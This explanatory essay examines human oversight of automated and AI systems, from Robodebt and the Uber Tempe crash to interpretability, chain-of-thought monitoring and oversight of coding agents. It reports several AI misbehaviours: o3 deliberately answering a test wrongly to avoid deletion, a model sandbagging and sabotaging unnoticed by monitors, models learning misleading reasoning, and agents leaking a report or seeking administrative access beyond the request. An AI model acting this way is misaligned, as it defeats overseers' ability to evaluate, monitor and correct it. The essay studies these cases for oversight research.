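Much of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from taking people out of the process. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. The system compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

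This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then honestly claimed benefits while unemployed for the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies before deciding whether a debt existed, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt moved much of that work to recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier.

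A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that using averages in this way would require a change in the law. It criticized ministers and senior officials most harshly.

Robodebt is a good argument for human review, since an employee with the payroll records could have stopped many of the false debts. But an employee told to check only the division would have approved every unlawful debt, and a manager could then have reported that a person had looked at each one. The choice to treat an average as proof of a debt most needed scrutiny, and senior people made it before the system produced any output. Green's concern about blame does not fit this case well, because the scheme left few frontline decision-makers to blame and the inquiry could investigate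 their superiors.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Green writes about governments, but Uber, a private company, relied on its employee in much the way he describes.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the final seconds. The car was approaching at 45 mph when it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The software tracked her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its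 braking system could not prevent one, and Uber had designed it not to brake just to soften the impact, relying on the driver to do that. The driver was looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and failing to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency to lose attention when monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) adds that the company had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

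The NTSB does not assign blame, and it was up to prosecutors to decide on criminal charges. In 2019 they announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver was clearly at fault. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention. That counts against a strong version of Green's first claim, because she could have done the job that evening. But the NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which a company can plan for. Uber put a person alone in a car on a repeated test route and made her attention the last defence against a known weakness in its software. Her presence gave Uber a reason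 to test an immature system on public roads, which is close to what Green fears governments will do.

### The moral crumple zone

The contrast between what happened to the driver and what happened to the company fits an idea from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The public treats the failure as human error, even though the operator had only limited control over the system.

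Her main examples are older than modern AI. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They were misled because they had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank and had to infer it from the level in another tank. Early news reports still focused on their mistakes. Aviation rules can also place the blame on the human. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then misunderstands the situation and crashes, the crash officially counts as the pilot's failure alone, because the autopilot met its standard.

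Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. She expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the system has behaved as its designers intended.

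That describes the first reactions in Tempe fairly well. Soon after the crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. But the driver had more control than Elish's definition suggests, because she could have put down her phone. The complaint is that she carried a large share of the blame for a risk Uber had helped to create, not that she was innocent. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and did not measure how often courts hold operators liable for failures they could not have prevented.

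Fear of prosecution can also make overseers worse at the job, because an employee who always follows the software does not bear the blame alone if a decision turns out to be wrong.

### Humanwashing

Companies can also use the promise of human oversight in their marketing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse writers and vendors of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the person does or whether it helps. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are.

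They object partly to the word "loop". In early diagrams of remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, so a person could stand at a definite point in the loop. A system that recommends rejecting a loan has no such return path. People also say they are keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they only mean keeping them informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they have only received information.

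Laws can reward companies for being vague about what their human overseers do. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim a human role without describing it. The GDPR gives them a similar reason, although the courts now look at what the person actually does.

They suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. The question is useful, but the conclusion can be too harsh, because a hospital may have a capable overseer whose work it has never measured. Their paper also describes a plausible practice without counting how many vendors make empty claims.

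In 2020, Ofqual, Britain's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Someone who knew only that outside experts were advising Ofqual might reasonably have assumed that those experts could stop a bad result.

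### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green doubts that better training or clearer explanations will solve the problem, and proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process.

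This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. A Polish ministry might have had to test job centre staff, under normal time pressure, on a set of interviews with some deliberately wrong profiles, and count how many of those profiles they corrected. If staff had corrected hardly any, the ministry could not have offered their judgement as a safeguard. Robodebt would have faced a harder question before any test of its reviewers, because its method was unlawful and no test result could have justified it. A similar rule for road tests might have required Uber to show that one person could stay attentive through hours of uneventful driving.

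In such tests, staff who know that researchers are watching will probably work more carefully than usual, and a short trial may include none of the rare failures that matter most. An arrangement that passes may also stop working later. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuously assessing how well the human control works, and warns that without this assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

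Public approval is also an imperfect safeguard, because voters may support a harsh system that affects only an unpopular minority such as benefit claimants. Delaying a new system can also do harm, because the existing process may be slow and biased, and it has probably never passed the test Green would apply to its replacement. An agency should compare the proposed combination of people and software with both the existing process and the software alone.

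### What a reviewer can still add

The best reply to Green is that a reviewer may learn facts the model didn't have. A Polish jobseeker whose main obstacle was missing from the 22 options could have explained it to the employee, and a Robodebt recipient could have produced a payslip. Experiments in which the person and the AI see the same information don't measure this advantage. Reviewers have it only if they have time to listen and the authority to act on what they hear.

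A right of appeal also has value that error rates do not measure. People who lose an income may want someone to hear their side and give reasons, even if the decision stays the same. Green's evidence about reviewers who approve thousands of outputs does little to undermine this benefit. But the people affected have to bring the appeals, and even a successful one may leave the system unchanged. Some Robodebt recipients challenged their debts before a tribunal and won. The government did not appeal those decisions, which avoided a more authoritative public ruling, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

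Johann Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows from democracies, which do not simply trust officials to behave well. Under his proposal, overseers would justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, have limited powers and decide together where possible. Their work would also be transparent and open to challenge in court.

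Laux and Green both want institutions to compensate for unreliable overseers. Green would not let an agency rely on oversight until it had evidence that the oversight worked, whereas Laux concentrates on limiting the damage when oversight fails. Laux's safeguards need testing too, since tired reviewers on a panel may all defer to the same recommendation.

Green's objection is strongest for high-volume decisions, such as benefit checks, where the reviewer sees little beyond the model's data, has a minute or two per case, and rarely finds out whether their judgement or the model's output was right. It also counts against making one person the last defence against a machine that seldom fails, as Uber did. It is much weaker when the reviewer is a doctor who can examine the patient, or an appeals officer who can call witnesses and reverse the result. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations,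 the EDPS sensibly suggests that the organisation presume the system is making the decisions by itself and protect people accordingly.

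## Why can an AI system's behaviour be opaque to the people who built it?

The developers of many modern AI systems don't know how those systems reach their outputs. If they could tell overseers, the overseers would catch more of the systems' mistakes. A system is *opaque* to people who need to know the reasons for its outputs but cannot find them out. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, traced opacity to three sources, using examples such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is that companies and governments may deliberately keep a system secret. The second is that most people lack the technical literacy to understand code, even if they can see it. The third is that machine learning optimises a very large number of values at once, which does not match the way people reason and find meaning.

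Poland's job-centre scoring was opaque mainly because the government kept the rules secret. Publishing them would have solved that problem, because anyone could then have added up the points. An agency that lacks technical literacy can hire people who have it. Neither remedy does much about the mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. An engineer with full access to a large model can read every number in it and still be unable to explain one of its answers.

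### A procedure that nobody wrote

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. The calculation depends on *parameters*, numbers that determine how strongly each step influences later ones. Developers start with random parameters and feed the model text, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They measure its error, which is larger the less probability it gave to the word that really comes next, "Austin". A training program then works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly higher, and adjusts them all:

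new value = old value − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as a parameter increases, so each adjustment moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Nobody writes the procedure a language model uses to work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, just as nobody writes the one DWP's fraud model uses. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of research at the AI company Anthropic, describes a model's strategies as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

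Examining a model piece by piece does not help much, because a single *neuron*, one of the model's small computing units, typically performs many functions that seem unrelated. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers suspect that it arises partly from *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

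Suppose two neurons represent three concepts: "tax" sets them to (1, 0), "rabbit" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" to (−0.5, −0.87). The two values together identify the concept, but the first neuron has the same value for "rabbit" and "Tuesday", so someone watching only that neuron could not tell them apart. If "rabbit" and "Tuesday" occur at once, their values add up to (−1, 0), which would cancel out "tax" if it were present too. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely coincide. Real models have far more neurons and concepts, and researchers have no list of which combination of values represents which concept.

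### What developers reward and what they want

Training improves whatever the developers measure, which may differ from what they want. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". The model had no information about such a person, but text like this usually continues with the name of a sport, so a guess is a good prediction even though it is a bad answer for someone who wants a fact. After further training as an assistant, the model's reply to a similar question was that it could find no record of him.

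Much of this further training relies on people rating the model's answers, so developers reward what raters like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This is a problem for human oversight, because training can make errors harder for a reviewer to notice without making them less common.

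Even with a sensible measure, it can be unclear what a system has learned. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the AI ignored the coin and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which one the AI had learned.

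### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers and their customers often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model gave the code, as well as on the flaws in it.

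Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a model on each set of answers. They then tested the models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

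The models fine-tuned on wrong advice became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the training data is also more likely to miss them.

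To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into *features*, which often correspond to concepts people recognise. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They strengthened and weakened these to see which ones controlled the malicious answers, and found ten that did. The most influential one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

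This suggests that the fine-tuning amplified a type of character the model had already learned to imitate. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains very little information about how a villain talks, so the model probably already had that information.

Later studies support this explanation and add detail. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models with public parameters. They made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening individual features. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that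 the harm varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will do on each.

Researchers understand this surprise fairly well, but only after the fact. A developer reading 6,000 samples of flawed code in 2024 would have had little reason to ask a model trained on them about robbing banks. The effect is also easier to produce in a laboratory than by accident. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. About 200 good examples were enough to reverse the damage from the insecure code, but someone has to notice the damage first. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on flawed medical records might miss it if it tests only the chatbot's medical answers.

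### Adding 36 and 59

Asking a system to explain itself seems easier than studying its features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simple sum. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get an estimate near 92. The other finds the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

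When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They checked that its internal calculation was the same in this conversation as when the model was given only the sum, so the explanation did not describe what the model had done. The model had learned to calculate because that made its predictions more accurate. It had learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, and nothing in its training required those explanations to match its own calculations.

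The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in contexts that don't obviously involve arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Someone who asked the model how it completes citations would be unlikely to learn that it uses this feature.

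A wrong explanation does no harm if the reader only wants to know whether 95 is correct, because the schoolbook method is a good way to check. But it can do a lot of harm if the reasons matter. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but its written explanation cites her low income. A loan officer could find the explanation reasonable, approve the rejection and never discover the discrimination.

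### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is more useful to an overseer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it to work out the answer. Developers have people or other AI systems check it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

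A chain of thought can still leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's summary describes a maths problem for which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it. Someone reading the steps would see an ordinary derivation and not know that the number came first. Lindsey and colleagues warn that relying on written reasoning may therefore be unacceptable for doctors. Developers cannot reliably fix this by penalising reasoning that looks bad. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead instead.

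In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of monitoring had become harder with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed documentation, which calls the decline "substantial". OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals coded reasoning in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

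The company also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, weaker detection could explain some of the drop. However, Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authority. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

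OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses *looped Transformers*, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation without producing text. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

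### Models that recognise tests

Testing can show how a system will behave even when nobody can explain why, but only if the system behaves the same way in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some of the evidence comes from the models' chains of thought. For example, when OpenAI's o3 model received strange tasks during evaluations, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that they might be tests.

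A model's test results sometimes change when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They gave o3 a chemistry test with a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted wrong ones.

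Human writing contains many accounts of people hiding an ability when revealing it would harm them. o3 may have continued that pattern from its training data, so this does not show that it wanted to survive. The experiment was also artificial, because the note stated the consequences of a high score. But whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw only the final answers would have underestimated the model's knowledge of chemistry.

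Running more tests does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but can tell it is being tested in nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. A company that increases its tests from 1,000 to 100,000 will measure that 0.1% much more precisely, but its estimate will still be ten times too low.

### How much can researchers see inside a model?

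Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and they have made progress. Lindsey and colleagues studied the sentence about Dallas and found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This is much stronger evidence than the model's own account would be, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

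They ran a similar experiment with a medical case. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking whether she had visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. A doctor could use this kind of evidence to see which diagnosis led to a suggestion. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues caution against trusting models on medical questions without involving an expert.

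A newer technique, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), detects concepts that a model could put into words but has not written. It measures how small changes in *h*, the list of numbers at one layer of the network, would affect the final layer and therefore the words the model goes on to produce. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives *J*. The tool then calculates *Jh* and converts it into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores show what the model is disposed to express, now or later.

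Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to a person's plan for a shopping trip, which the person can describe, rather than to the brain activity that controls posture. When the researchers suppressed the concepts, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The tool may help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. During some evaluations, it found internal representations of words, such as "fake" and "fictional", that did not appear in the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the tool found "secretly" and "trick".

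These successes can give too favourable an impression of the field. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples explain only a small fraction of what the model does. They study a simplified copy of the model built from 30 million features, and nobody can interpret the parts of the original that the copy fails to reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues call their tool imperfect. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network, and it cannot detect most of the model's features. Bengio and colleagues add that interpretability methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

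Both papers also come from Anthropic, which was studying its own models. Outsiders can check the methods on models whose parameters are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction of this kind, but such checks don't confirm the findings about Claude.

Interpretability is therefore better at raising suspicions than at ruling them out. If a company finds the words "secretly" and "trick" inside its coding assistant, it has a good reason to delay the release. It learns much less from finding nothing alarming, because the problem may lie in the part of the model that the tool cannot read. In the malicious-code example, the researchers also knew in advance what was wrong.

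### Why tested reliability may matter more than an explanation

Regulators already approve things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists discovered how it relieves pain. Patients most needed evidence that it worked and what its side effects were. Similarly, good evidence that a system rarely makes mistakes, and makes them equally often for different groups, protects a loan applicant more than a diagram of the system's features does. A complete account of billions of parameters would also be too long for anyone to use.

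Many safety-critical industries require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

Part of the difficulty is that it takes many tests to show that a system rarely fails. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A regulator who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* tests. A system would have to pass about 30,000 tests in a row before the regulator could be that confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases. This is feasible if a computer can check the answers, but far more expensive if several radiologists have to agree on the correct reading of every scan.

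The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests were still similar to those of more reliable models, because the tests didn't include the conversations in which the errors occurred. There is no sign that the models were hiding anything.

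Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. If researchers find that a scan-reading tool relies on marks left by a particular scanner, a regulator can ask for tests on images from other machines. Interpretability may also reveal whether a model recognised that it was being tested, and help investigators after an accident. But a regulator can act without a full explanation. It can require evidence that a system is reliable for a specific use and restrict the system to that use, for example by allowing a tool tested only on adults' scans to read only adults' scans.

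## How can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Someone who asks a chatbot how to tidy up a company's files can ignore the answer, but an agent given the same job may move and delete files before anyone checks what it is doing. People can oversee agents by approving their actions, watching them work, limiting what they can reach, or having another AI system check them. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

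### From one answer to hundreds of actions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Checking a hundred actions for 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, using up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

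Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious damage, the chance of getting through *n* actions safely is 0.999ⁿ. For 500 actions that is about 61%, so roughly two in five such tasks would do serious damage, even though a reviewer checking any one action would almost certainly find it harmless.

Steps that look harmless separately can also cause harm together. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Programmers write reports and use such sites every day, so a reviewer had to know both what the report contained and who could read the site to recognise the leak.

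Some actions, such as sending an email, are also impossible to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

### Asking a person to approve

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent waits for a person's approval before each action. Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, until Anthropic began replacing that default in August 2026. Users approved 97% of the requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe.

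Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

These testers did much worse than the participants in experiments where the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, which supports the idea that people stop checking when errors are rare. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

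Many users also avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

Agents would make much better use of people's attention if they asked for approval only of risky actions. In the example above, someone who reviewed only the irreversible actions would see four requests instead of 500. However, somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky, which is difficult because uploading a file can be routine or disastrous depending on the file and the destination. A list of risky actions will also miss some harmful combinations of actions that are safe individually.

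People do seem to engage with bigger questions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. They were at least reading the plans, but some may just have preferred a different design, so the rejections don't show that they were good at spotting danger.

### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

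Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy by experienced users, from approving each step to monitoring the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is also weak evidence that users are watching for harm, because they often interrupt for other reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user had enough help or wanted to take over.

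Watching an agent is easy when its turn is short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and someone watching an agent for that long has much the same problem staying attentive as Uber's safety driver in Tempe. They also have to react in time, and a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can stop it.

An agent can reduce this burden by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An overseer who relies on the agent's questions has no protection against mistakes that the agent does not flag as doubtful.

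### Limiting what an agent can reach

Organisations can run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files, systems and websites they can reach. These limits apply all the time, whether or not anyone notices a dangerous action. For example, an agent cannot delete a database that it has no access to.

Sandboxes and permission limits take effort to maintain and make agents less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but difficult to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the network has to leave the sandbox. Permissions also tend to be wider than the task requires. At Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. If the agent had been unable to assign such roles, nobody would have needed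 to catch the attempt.

### An AI reviewer that can call a person

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing individual approvals with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions before they take effect. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review. For other actions, a fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and the second model then reasons more carefully about what the filter blocked. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot change its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

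Anthropic gave this reviewer the same dangerous commands that it had shown the 1,053 testers. Its published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The AI reviewer caught 89% of the commands. If a tester had also checked every command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, because testers noticed only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed. A person could still help by checking only a few difficult cases, since they would have more time for each and more reason to take them seriously, but the experiment did not test this.

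The reviewer did less well with actions that agents had really attempted. An earlier version missed about nine of 52 cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

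The same version also raised false alarms, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, it would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. That error rate is acceptable if a false alarm only makes the agent try another route. But if a person had to review every blocked action, five out of six alarms would be false, and the reviewer would soon learn to dismiss them.

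Almost all of this evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own product, and some of it is weaker than it looks. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%), but users had chosen which to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, attackers hid instructions in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models without the reviewer, so the test is very little evidence of what the reviewer adds. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, did a more useful test. It found attacks that got past the reviewer, and Anthropic used them to reduce the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's tests from 12% to 7%.

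### What experienced developers check and skip

Company data can show how often people click a button, but not what they think they are checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Sixteen of the developers used agents several times a week.

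The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into small tasks they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning while it worked. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, so they stopped it and started again.

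The developers spoke most about reviewing the finished code. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what it was for. One whose work was part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change other parts, which meant reading everything again.

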